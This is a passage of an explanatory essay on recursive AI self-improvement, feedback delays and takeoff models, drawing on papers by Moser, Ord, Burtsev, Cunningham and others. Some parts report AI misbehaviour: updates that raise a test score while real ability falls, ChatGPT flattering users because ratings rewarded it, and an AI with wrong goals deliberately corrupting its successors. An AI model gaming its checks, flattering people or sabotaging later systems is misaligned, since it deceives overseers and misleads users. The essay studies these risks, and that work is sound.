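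Lambert's first reason is that agents are good at improving a single metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and keep many metrics from getting worse. Lower training error does not guarantee a model that people find more useful. In the later stages of training, he says, over 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse elsewhere. He also recalls that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, software that automatically searched for better model designs, but it never changed how he worked.

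He also doubts that thousands of agents can work usefully on one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can manage 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Similar models also tend to produce similar solutions. People will still argue over which projects get the computing budget, however good the agents become.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic replies to this kind of objection by arguing that big new ideas, such as the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if AI never learned to choose research directions, each person could direct much more research than before. Anthropic adds that judgement may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

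The automated researchers partly answer Lambert's point about parallel work. Nine vague starting points, which a person could write in a few minutes, were enough to keep the agents from converging, and after that they found their own tasks. OpenAI's staff have also quickly found more work for agents than a handful could do. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, which rose to $2,400 by October. Part of that rise may reflect more expensive models, and spending doesn't measure discoveries, but the rise suggests that researchers had not yet run out of uses for agents.

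Lambert's point about narrow scores has held up better. Agents nearly closed the gap on the measure they were optimising, but the one method tried at production scale made no clear difference. Still, his argument doesn't show that progress will be linear. If agents waste 80% of their effort, a company with ten times as much effort still gets twice as much useful work. Losses rule out acceleration only if they grow fast enough to cancel the extra effort, and he doesn't measure how fast they grow.

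### Has the improver itself improved?

A loop that changes its own improver does not necessarily make the improver better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked how often researchers test for this. They searched for papers up to 17 October 2026 and found 90 studies that ran a loop and described it as recursive self-improvement:

| Evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
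| Tested the final system on something beyond the development tasks, at least in part | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Tested it on tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Compared an earlier and a later improver fairly, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

The second row matters because selection alone can make an agent appear to improve. Suppose an agent tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps any that beats the best score so far. If the scores contain independent random noise, Chen and colleagues calculate that the agent will accept about four changes, and that its final score will exceed its first by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the score would rise by nearly four points, but a fresh set of tasks would show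 no gain on average.

Comparing improvers is harder. In an ordinary run, the system and its improver change together, so later gains may be larger because the improver is better or because the system has become easier to improve. To separate the two, researchers have to give the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then see which produces the better successor. The MetaRSI project did this. Its updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9, which is evidence of a recursive gain, at least in that setting.

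The studies are probably somewhat weaker than the table implies. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and when people checked a random sample, a third reader sided with the human coder in 174 of 177 disagreements. Among the self-improvement studies in that sample, 45% had tested on tasks not used for selection and 14% had tested repeated runs. However, studies that skipped a test might have passed it. Of the 26 studies, 23 made some comparison related to the improver, and the new process did better in 22 of those.

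Most of these studies concern tasks such as code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and repeating an experiment is fairly cheap. A company that wanted the same evidence about its main models would have to build two successors, one with the old model's help and one with the new model's. Building them in parallel would lose little time, but the company would have to pay for a second large training run mainly to learn about the first.

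### No automatic check can catch everything

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check can perfectly identify improvements if agents can be arbitrary programs. The check they consider is a gate, a program that takes the current agent and a proposed replacement as input and always decides whether to accept the replacement. A perfect gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else.

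For any given gate, the proof builds a replacement that the gate misjudges. Suppose the current agent scores 0 and an agent that outputs 1 would score 1. The replacement first runs the gate on its own code, which a standard theorem about self-referring programs makes possible. If the gate accepts it, the replacement outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better than the current agent. If the gate rejects it, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

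Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Keeping its code secret makes the awkward program harder to find, but the program still exists. The proof doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, although people make mistakes too.

This result covers the worst case, and Moser and colleagues stress that it does not make self-improvement impossible. A gate can avoid false approvals by rejecting every change, or avoid missing improvements by accepting every change. A more useful compromise is to accept only changes that are mathematically proven to help. This prevents false approvals, but the gate must still miss infinitely many real improvements.

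Companies already avoid this problem in another way, by limiting the test. If the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps and considers at most B candidates, it can try them all and pick one that scores better within the limit, if one exists. The proof's construction then fails, because a candidate that ran the whole gate inside itself would exceed T steps and score 0.

But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that pass this gate while the system gets worse, without any cheating. The system starts out solving 100 tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so its score is 0. Each update makes the system fast enough on one task for it to count, but breaks its ability to solve another that had never counted toward the score. Every update therefore improves the only measure available. After 50 updates, the score has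 risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from 100 to 50.

The argument from delay describes the same danger, with months of use in place of slow computations. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the quick test for each round and occasionally running a much longer one, which would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast the true score could fall between long tests if the system adapted to the testing schedule.

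## Whether learning from cheap feedback carries over to slow tasks

Each of the seven cases has a quick way to score an AI's work. They differ in how long the real outcome takes, how well the quick score predicts it, and how much a developer gains by running more copies.

| Case | Delay before the real outcome | Quality of the cheap evaluator | Value of parallel trials | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
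| Games and proofs | Almost none | Exact | High | Very many, each very short |
| Coding agents | Minutes for failed tests, a year or more for bad design | Good for correctness, weaker for quality | High for faults that users notice | Many, about five hours each with live users |
| Robots | Seconds | Good for walking and flying, weaker for handling objects | High in simulation, lower with real machines | Several, to correct the simulator and retrain |
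| Self-driving cars | Seconds, but deaths are very rare | Injuries are a fair guide to deaths | Essential for proving safety | One for each increase in risk |
| Chatbots | Months for some effects on users | Ratings can reward flattery | Low for slow effects | One per version, roughly every ten weeks |
| Medicines | Months to years | From reliable to deadly | Faster recruitment, same treatment time | Few, because each takes years |
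| AI research | Hours for small experiments, months for a full-size model | Good for the speed of code, uncertain at full scale | High for small experiments, limited by cost for large ones | Many, since each model helps build the next |

AI has improved fastest where the quick score closely matched the goal, whatever the subject. Where the two differed, training tended to produce models that scored well without meeting the goal, as when ChatGPT flattered its users. Running more copies of a system shortens the wait for rare outcomes, such as road deaths, but not for outcomes that develop slowly, such as a lung drug's effect.

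If the skills an AI learns on quick tasks carry over to slow ones, practice on quick tasks could still help it learn in every case, but that practice can't replace the results that regulators need.

### Reed and Davidson on what an isolated AI could learn

Reed considers what would happen if AI took over AI research inside a data centre, with little contact with the rest of the economy. He argues that it would not quickly become good at everything:

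1. An AI gets good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need for that practice.
3. A more efficient learner doesn't solve the problem, because for most tasks the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulation doesn't solve it either. The AI can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand, and markets depend on preferences that nobody knows in advance.

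He therefore thinks the data will come only from using AI throughout the economy. An AI that stayed in the data centre would get better at its own tests but only appear to be approaching superintelligence. He calls this a Goodhart singularity, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

Tom Davidson answers objections of this kind in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by distinguishing a trained model from the learning algorithm that produced it. A network trained on chess is of little use for Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. Engineers designed the Transformer, the network type behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved for life on the savanna but can also learn string theory.

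Davidson expects AI to invent a much better learning algorithm during a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software improvements speed up AI progress with little growth in hardware. The resulting AI would know little about most jobs when first deployed, but it would learn each one from about as much data as a person needs, or less. Companies could gather that data in a few months.

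### How far practice on one task helps with another

Reed and Davidson agree that what today's models learn in training carries over poorly to other tasks. Reed points to Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, where one engineer may spend a week on a single weakness of a leading model. If training in one area reliably raised ability everywhere, AI companies would have little reason to pay for such piecemeal work. Davidson thinks what models learn through reinforcement learning still carries over only to a limited extent.

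Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% time horizon is roughly 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's usual tasks. The author had expected it to be four times longer. In two experiments with software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low.

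Much of this advantage comes from feedback during the job. The AI writes a set of tests and keeps changing the program until it passes, so most mistakes do little lasting damage. However well it was trained, it lacks that advantage on a task whose result arrives in three months. The author also finds that judgement transfers poorly between fields and improves more slowly than general ability. These are one researcher's estimates as of March 2026, based partly on private experiments, and several stronger models have come out since.

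Some methods transfer better than others. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) compares three automatic methods for improving an agent on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 task set. All three raised the agent's success rate on the tasks they worked with. Only RELAI-VCL also raised it on unseen tasks and kept improving the agent when those tasks were added in a second round. Over the whole experiment, its agent passed 76.4% of tasks on average, compared with 66.0% and 64.6% for the other two methods and 58.7% for the original agent. The difference may arise because RELAI-VCL rejects any change that improves performance on new tasks but worsens it on old ones. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue.

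Reed's premise that skill needs practice therefore describes today's models fairly well, but it is too strong as a general rule. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June after about 50 hours of play. Cotra counts this as success without special training for the game. Reed argues that reading about a game doesn't teach an AI to play it, and he compares training language models to training AlphaZero on chess commentary. Fable had probably read many guides to Pokémon, and in this case reading combined with a few days of play was enough. However, Fable could see the result of most moves within seconds.

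### What 1,000 people could record in four months

Reed says that for most jobs, AI companies are where they would have been with programming if the internet had never existed. Programmers have published billions of lines of code, which is the work itself, while managers and negotiators have mostly published descriptions and advice, with no record of each step and what followed.

Davidson proposes creating the records by having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras. Within four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience (1,000 people times four months is 333 years). That is more than eight 40-year careers. An event that happens to a worker once in ten years would appear about 33 times.

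But no recording would last longer than four months. If a decision takes L months to show its result, the recordings include both the decision and the result only for decisions made in the first 4 − L months:

| Time until the result | Share of decisions with a recorded result | Amount of such experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 94% | 314 years |
| 1 month | 75% | 250 years |
| 3 months | 25% | 83 years |
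| 6 months | 0% | None |

Recording a million people instead of 1,000 would multiply the last column by 1,000, but the bottom row would still be zero. Some of the 1,000 would be starting a two-year project and others finishing one, so the recordings would cover every stage, but they wouldn't show whether a particular choice in the first month caused a particular failure in the last.

When recordings of people's work end before the results are known, companies can get around the problem in several ways. They can keep collecting results after the recording stops, though training then has to wait for them. They can search their archives for old decisions whose results are already known. They can also rely on what the people in the recordings have already learned from slow results. For example, a wedding planner with twenty years' experience may refuse to put a marquee on soft ground, and an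 AI can copy that habit even if its training data includes no marquees that sank.

Copying is probably the best route to ordinary competence in slow jobs. It works less well when an AI makes mistakes that no person would make, because neither the archives nor the experts' habits show the consequences of those mistakes. It is also a poor guide to anything people have never done, such as running a company with a million AI employees.

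Collecting the recordings may also take longer than four months. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the work and helped the AI when it got stuck, the AI would first need months of data, and the first attempt would fail. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI labs, says such recordings are probably too unstructured for current methods, and that building environments depends on scarce experts. Davidson replies that a much better learner could use messy data, as people do, so the objection that the recordings are too unstructured is strongest if no such learner is developed.

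Many companies may refuse to share records that give them an edge over competitors. In the Forethought essay, Davidson suggests exclusive deals in which an AI trained on a company's data works only for that company. He admits that the AI would learn more slowly than from pooled data and that some companies would still refuse. Even so, he guesses that in competitive industries AI could automate most work within a year of the explosion.

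Reed is therefore right that much of the data is missing today, but for most jobs with quick results, getting it is a matter of money and negotiation. For jobs with slow results, it also means waiting for the results. His claim that more efficient learning can't help is true only where there is no data at all. A few hundred examples may be enough for a learner that needs only fifty, even if they would be useless to one that needs a million.

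### Simulating customers and competitors

Reed's most original argument, which he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is about markets. People reveal what they want by choosing among things on offer. Before a company offers a new product, nobody has made the choices that would show its value, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. He compares this to the twelve-hour board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks preparing for it, but his plans usually fail within minutes of playing against other people.

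The argument is strong for a new kind of restaurant but weak for booking a flight, because most travellers want to arrive on time with their luggage at a reasonable price, and airlines have decades of evidence of this. Many jobs involve meeting wishes that people have expressed millions of times. A simulator could learn those wishes from past sales, much as engineers learn a motor's behaviour from recordings, though it might be wrong about how customers react to something unfamiliar.

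Competition is harder to simulate because the opponents keep changing. In a 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan doubts that running a company successfully is a definite ability an AI could have, since success means having an edge over rivals, who can use the same AI. Cotra agrees that the standard would keep rising. Practice against copies helps somewhat, as it did for the racing drones, but those drones all had the same goal and a fixed course. Companies also compete for customers whose preferences change in response to what the companies do.

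The market argument therefore applies more to how broad an isolated AI's abilities can become than to how fast it can improve at AI research. Reed himself makes an exception for programming, where an AI company is its own customer and can quickly see whether a tool helps.

His other reason for doubting simulation applies more widely. An AI that designs its own tests for an unfamiliar job may leave out whatever makes the job difficult. One example is the robot whose faulty success check approved hundreds of failures. A few real attempts can expose a bad test, but only if their results come soon.

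### Whether a better learner would cope with delay

Learning algorithms often transfer far better than the models they produce, as Davidson says, but most of his examples moved between subjects without moving from quick results to slow ones. AlphaZero's algorithm received an exact score at the end of every game, in Go as in chess. A Transformer learning to predict text or sound can immediately compare each prediction with its training data. Neither example shows that an algorithm developed with immediate results would still work well when results came three months late. AlphaZero's algorithm would be impractical for the booking agent, because nobody could wait for corrections from 44 million bookings.

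The human brain is Davidson's best example because it learns from delayed results, but evolution shaped it over a very long time through real lives and deaths. Reed makes a related point about continual learning, or learning on the job while keeping earlier skills. He asks how researchers in a data centre could tell which of two continual-learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on.

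Davidson proposes that researchers develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real ones, and keep only what transfers. He suggests moving from mathematics and code to the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and outdated government computer systems. This design is sensible, and it tests for transfer on purpose, which evolution never did. Researchers could also make the AI cope with late feedback without having to wait for it themselves, for example by hiding the score of each simulated project until the AI had worked on a thousand others.

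Anthropic's nine automated researchers provide a small test of the idea, since they invented training methods, not just answers. Some methods carried over to new tasks much better than others, and the researchers learned which ones did only by trying them. People may overestimate how well algorithms transfer in general because they remember the Transformer and forget the many designs that worked on only one problem.

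A better algorithm also cannot recover information that its data lacks. No learner, however efficient, could have discovered from heartbeat recordings alone that the heart drugs of the 1980s were killing patients.

Davidson thinks AI could come to learn as efficiently as people in four ways: better training from scratch, better use of what a model reads and does during a task, training data the AI makes for itself, and entirely new designs. He is unsure about the first, because it is unclear how much more efficient training from scratch has become for language models. Reed is more sceptical and credits most of the past gains to better data.

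Difficulty learning from few examples could affect AI research too. Davidson notes that today's models understand the Transformer because people wrote millions of posts and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, only a few AI-written papers will describe it. The AI may then be worse at using the new design than the old one, unless it produces many varied examples to learn from. He calls this burden a "paradigm tax" and expects AI companies to be able to handle it.

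### How quickly agents learn during a task

Cotra told Narayanan in 2025 that she had looked for good measurements of efficient learning and found none, because it is hard to show that a model didn't already know what it seems to learn. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, partly solves this problem. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, mathematics, office work and games, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. The agents can run their own tests at any time and submit work to a separate judge, which returns a score or comments.

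Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far follows a simple curve:

S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢₐ/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, Sₘₐₓ is the score the curve levels off at, tₘᵢₐ is the time needed to reach half that score, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve, so it gained more from hour two to hour four (6.7 points) than in the next eight hours (5.6 points).

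The ByteDance team compared generations of models on 18 tasks where all the models started out about equally badly, scoring around 7 points. Over the next two hours, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved its score by roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). The team estimates that this gain doubled about every three months across the leading models. Newer models didn't always submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions improved the score.

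Part of the gain may come from better thinking rather than better learning, since a stronger model can improve its work without any feedback. In another experiment, on 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked for twelve hours without a break and 36.1 when it kept the best of six separate two-hour attempts. The agent was therefore using what it had found out earlier in the run, not just trying more often.

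This is the best evidence for Davidson's view that AI can learn efficiently during a task, but the feedback came within hours at most. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the first detected gravitational-wave signal from raw data. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, of which 27 clearly improved the score. If each result had taken 90 days and the agent had waited for it before trying again, the same submissions would have taken 55 years. Even if four more doublings of learning speed cut the number of submissions to 14, the agent would still need about three and a half years.

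An agent must also retain what it learns from one task for use in the next. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests this with sequences of office tasks that use 19 simulated applications and nearly 24,000 real files, and finds that it remains a key challenge for current agents. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan says research on continual learning has concentrated on stopping models from forgetting. He thinks people do something more useful when they sleep on a problem, because they come back with a better way of representing it.

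### Forecasts with results weeks later

Most tests of learning on the job give the agent clear feedback. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, the agent finds out after each task whether it succeeded or what the right answer was, and the evaluator never makes a mistake. Outside these tests, results are often late and ambiguous.

*FinEvolveBench* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under those harder conditions. The agents read financial news and predicted how the stocks of 31 Chinese industries would perform relative to the whole market over the next 10, 20 and 40 trading days. They received each result only after that period had passed. The test replays 300 trading days in order, from January 2025 to March 2026.

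The researchers gave two language models five kinds of memory for past predictions and results. Some stored earlier cases, and others had the model write down general lessons. The models' parameters stayed fixed. Two scores measured how well the predictions tracked each industry over time and how well they ranked the industries on a given day.

Testing five memory methods on two models, over three periods and using two scores, gave 60 comparisons with the same model without a memory. Memory helped in only 14 of them. On average, one model did worse with every method, and the other did very slightly better with one method.

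A prediction from 30 May 2025 shows how experience can mislead an agent. Without a memory, the agent predicted that transport shares would lag behind the market, and they did, by almost 11 percentage points over the next 40 trading days. With four of the five memory methods, it predicted the opposite. In two of those four, the memory included a lesson from earlier cases that tariff relief helps shipping. The agent noted the bad news, including a 19.8% fall in US goods imports, but gave more weight to the old lesson.

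The experiment doesn't show that delay caused the failures. Memory helped in 5 of 20 comparisons with a 10-day delay, 3 of 20 with a 20-day delay and 6 of 20 with a 40-day delay, so longer delays didn't make it less useful. One method, ReasoningBank, did best at 40 days with both models. Random price movements, changing conditions and the rarity of similar events may matter more. Share prices are also an extreme case, since forecasts made without a memory scored only about 0.02 to 0.07 and a perfect score is 1.

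The delay did limit how many lessons could build on one another. In 300 trading days, an agent can make only seven 40-day predictions if it waits for each result before making the next. Larger models, or training that updates the model's weights, might learn more from those seven results.

These findings complicate both Reed's and Davidson's arguments. Reed writes that "signal is sovereign", but the agents here received more than a year of real market results and mostly failed to benefit. Real-world feedback isn't enough if the learner can't tell a lasting pattern from a coincidence. Davidson's argument requires a learner that can make this distinction, and these five methods don't provide one. However, Zhu and colleagues also show how researchers could look for such a learner without waiting for new results, because a computer can replay a year of old news and prices as fast as the model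 can read them.

Replays work for forecasts because a small forecaster's predictions don't affect the market. They work less well for an agent whose actions affect the outcome. For example, old records show what happened after an agent booking travel chose one connection, but often not what would have happened if it had chosen another. A model may also have learned how old events turned out if its training data includes later news.

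### The tests that Cotra and Narayanan discussed

In 2025 Cotra and Narayanan tried to agree on observations that would show which of them was right. Narayanan said he would change his view if developers produced a real-world skill purely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent that could plan a wedding reliably would convince him even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to be a barrier for long. He would also give weight to a general assistant that worked without special preparation, or to AI companies handing their systems broad authority over staff and money.

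| Observation | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A real-world skill developed mostly in a laboratory | Yes for drone racing and robot walking, but self-driving cars needed years on public roads |
| An agent that reliably plans weddings, at any price | Cotra knew of none in August |
| A general-purpose assistant that sends emails, books flights and works well from the start | Unclear, since in August Cotra could not confirm that one had organised a child's party |
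| AI systems with broad authority inside AI companies | Partly, because agents do much of the coding and many research tasks, but people still do most of the planning |

The racing drone meets the wording of his first test but perhaps not its purpose, because the skills he named all depend on other people, who are harder to simulate than air and motors.

In January 2026, Cotra turned some of these ideas into forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. She gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would be able to organise a birthday party for around 20 guests, and about a 20% chance that it would be able to organise a typical wedding with 100. The party involves invitations, food, a cake and a budget, while the wedding adds months of negotiation with a venue, caterers and photographers.

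When she checked in mid-August, AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on schedule in logistics. She thought every component of the party was within reach but couldn't point to an agent that had put them together. She considered the wedding clearly out of reach and blamed the agents' reliability and judgement. Lack of demand probably doesn't explain that failure, since Planned Obsolescence notes that companies have an obvious incentive to offer the service.

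This pattern fits Narayanan's position better than a theory that skill at mathematics and code quickly carries over to everything else. It is weaker evidence against Davidson's view, because he predicts that AI will learn ordinary jobs quickly only after it has developed a much better learning algorithm.

Cotra named no single observation that would change her mind, but she offered an explanation that later evidence can test. She suspected that agents were unreliable because they could not notice their own errors or learn from little data. Once AI matched people at both, it might become reliable without years of data collection for each job. Narayanan accepted that this was possible but thought slow progress more likely.

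Since then the two abilities seem to have developed differently. *EdgeBench* found rapid gains in learning during a task. The Princeton study of reliability found that agents had become better at estimating how often they succeed, but hardly better at telling which of their attempts had failed. An agent that can't tell which attempts failed has to wait for someone else to find the failure, which may not happen until the wedding day if the task is planning a wedding.

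## What feedback delay does to takeoff forecasts

Slow feedback could delay an AI takeoff itself, or only the point when people can trust and use the results. Suppose a company needs three months to build a new model and a year of real use to find out whether the model is reliable. If it must wait for the year's results before building the next model, each generation takes 15 months, and four take five years. If it must wait for them only before giving the model important work, it can build four generations in the first year, though none will have a complete record by then.

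One full turn of the self-improvement loop, or generation, takes 15 months in one case and three months in the other. Real companies probably fall in between. A developer would learn little about how to train the next research agent from a year of customers' flight bookings. But if the agent that helps to train new models has a hidden fault, several generations may inherit it before anyone notices.

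### What a minimum generation time rules out

Mathematical models of self-improvement often use the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ

where A is the AI's capability, t is time, k sets the speed, and r describes how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is more than 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Few if any researchers expect an infinitely capable machine. They expect the real process to depart from the equation before that date, but perhaps only after a period of extremely fast growth.

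Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows how much this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice AI improves in rounds, so Ord uses

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where n counts completed rounds and f(Aₙ) is the improvement that a system of capability Aₙ makes in the next one. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any date, however steep f is.

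It can still grow faster than exponentially. Suppose each round adds the square of current capability, starting from 1, and takes three months:

| Months | Capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 + 1² = 2 |
| 6 | 2 + 2² = 6 |
| 9 | 6 + 6² = 42 |
| 12 | 42 + 42² = 1,806 |

After 15 months, capability is about 3.3 million. Under the same rule, continuous improvement would make capability infinite after three months, when the system that improves in rounds has only reached 2. A minimum generation time therefore greatly changes the mathematics, but growth is still so fast that the delay wouldn't reassure anyone worried about the following year.

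Nobody has shown that AI follows a squared rule, and a capability of 1,806 doesn't mean 1,806 times as intelligent. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The squared-rule example still shows that generation time differs from doubling time. Every round takes three months, but capability doubles once in the first round and more than five times in the fourth, or about once every 17 days.

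Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. If they take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, infinitely many fit into six months. If they take 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. About 30 fit into the first year and about 1,640 into the second.

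Ord illustrates the fast case with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI systems take over the research needed to double computer speeds. Since they run on those computers, each doubling halves the time they need for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

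If every doubling also requires a three-month test in the real world, the first ten doublings take six and a half years instead of just under four. By then, testing takes up nearly all of the time for each doubling, so computer speed doubles about every three months. Growth is then exponential and no longer reaches a singularity, although computers would still get 16 times faster every year.

Ord thinks there is very likely a limit to how short a round of self-improvement can get. An agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects such gains to run out soon if the model inside stays the same. Designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. In the explosion he sketches, progress accelerates while AI shortens the rounds, settles into fast exponential growth once they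 can't get shorter, and finally levels off. If each round must wait for real-world results, the minimum length is greater and the exponential growth is slower. He also warns that even without an explosion, a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### How delay slows the spread of an improvement

Burtsev's model of the loop follows a single improvement. Suppose a team finds a technique that puts its AI 1% ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Later models build on that lead, which may grow or fade. The outcome depends on

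R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much a gain in capability would raise research productivity if there were no obstacles. χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment in the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. The lead grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

The delay, τ, does not appear in R. In this model, waiting longer for results can't turn a growing lead into a fading one. It only changes the speed. As Burtsev shows, the growth rate of the lead approaches ln(R)/τ as research throughput rises, so its doubling time approaches

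τ × ln 2 / ln R

Burtsev uses a delay of six months as a plausible figure. The table shows the fastest possible doubling times for that delay and for one that is 90 days longer:

| R | Six-month delay | With 90 days added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 months | 34 months |
| 1.5 | 10 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 4.5 months |

The extra wait makes each doubling take 50% longer. If the original delay were three months, the same wait would make each doubling take twice as long.

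These figures probably overstate the effect of a mandatory 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes. They assume that the wait adds its full length to the delay, but researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. They also assume very high research throughput. When research is slow, the delay accounts for less of the total time. For example, if R = 1.2 and growing difficulty alone would cut research productivity by 63% a year, the lead doubles in about five and a half years with a six-month delay and about six and a half years with a nine-month delay, which is only 18% longer.

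Burtsev also simulates the whole path from today's AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then to superintelligence, with a six-month delay throughout:

| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Weak, with R always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| R slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strongest | 4.5 | 0.45 |

None of these numbers is a forecast, because the first row takes its AGI date from expert surveys and Burtsev chose the other settings to show different kinds of behaviour. In the last row, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes about five and a half months, which is less than the six-month delay. This can happen because improvements from the previous six months are still arriving while AI works on the next ones. A six-month delay therefore doesn't guarantee six months' warning between one level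 and the next.

The weak-feedback row matters too. Even when each individual gain fades, AI's help with research brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years.

### When skipping the wait saves time

A company can also choose how long to wait. It can build its next model with improvements that have passed only quick tests, which shortens τ. Some of those improvements will turn out not to work, which lowers χ and therefore R.

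Suppose waiting for better evidence lengthens the delay from six months to nine, and R is 2 when the company waits. At high throughput, a lead then doubles every nine months. If the company skips the wait and loses 30% of the gains to undetected failures, R falls to 1.4 and the doubling time rises to about 12 months, despite the shorter delay. Skipping the wait is faster only if the company loses less than about 21% of the gains.

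The stronger the loop, the larger the share of its gains a company can lose and still come out ahead by skipping the wait. If R is 4 with the wait, it can lose up to 37%. The incentive to skip real-world evidence may therefore grow as AI gets better at research, which is when mistakes could matter most.

The size of such losses is uncertain. Anthropic's automated researchers found a method that worked on a small model but made no clear difference on Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that many gains disappear at full scale. However, the researchers discovered this by training a larger model, without months of public use. In his Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson makes a similar point about AI research in general. AI companies have unrestricted access to the place where their research agents work, so they can study and correct what goes wrong there.

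Hidden faults are the main exception. Ord notes that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A company that found such a fault late might have to go back to the last model it trusted and lose everything it had built since.

### Narrow and broad capability

Research ability could improve quickly while other abilities lag behind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents this by distinguishing narrow capability, which an AI needs to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into self-improvement, so it can accelerate on its own, for example if a lack of data holds back broad capability.

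They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration of both. They also say the gap could close if a narrow system, optimizing only for its benchmark scores, discovered an algorithm that learns from very little data, which would then help it with everything else.

Their condition for acceleration has three factors and no term for delay:

return to research × research gain per point of capability × points gained per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

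They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled. They set the last factor at 6.5, the number of points AI gains when the computing power behind it rises about 2.7-fold (they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power). The remaining factor, how much each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research, must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

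Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Opus 4.7. Under this model, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9%. The index rose 16 points in the period before Anthropic's staff reported their fourfold gain in output, and a 9% gain per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. At the threshold rate of 15% per point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold.

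The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. They don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. Crossing it would not start a sudden change, however. In Burtsev's model, a lead grows so slowly when R is just above 1 that the new phase looks like ordinary progress.

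Acceleration could also come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up, so that its overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

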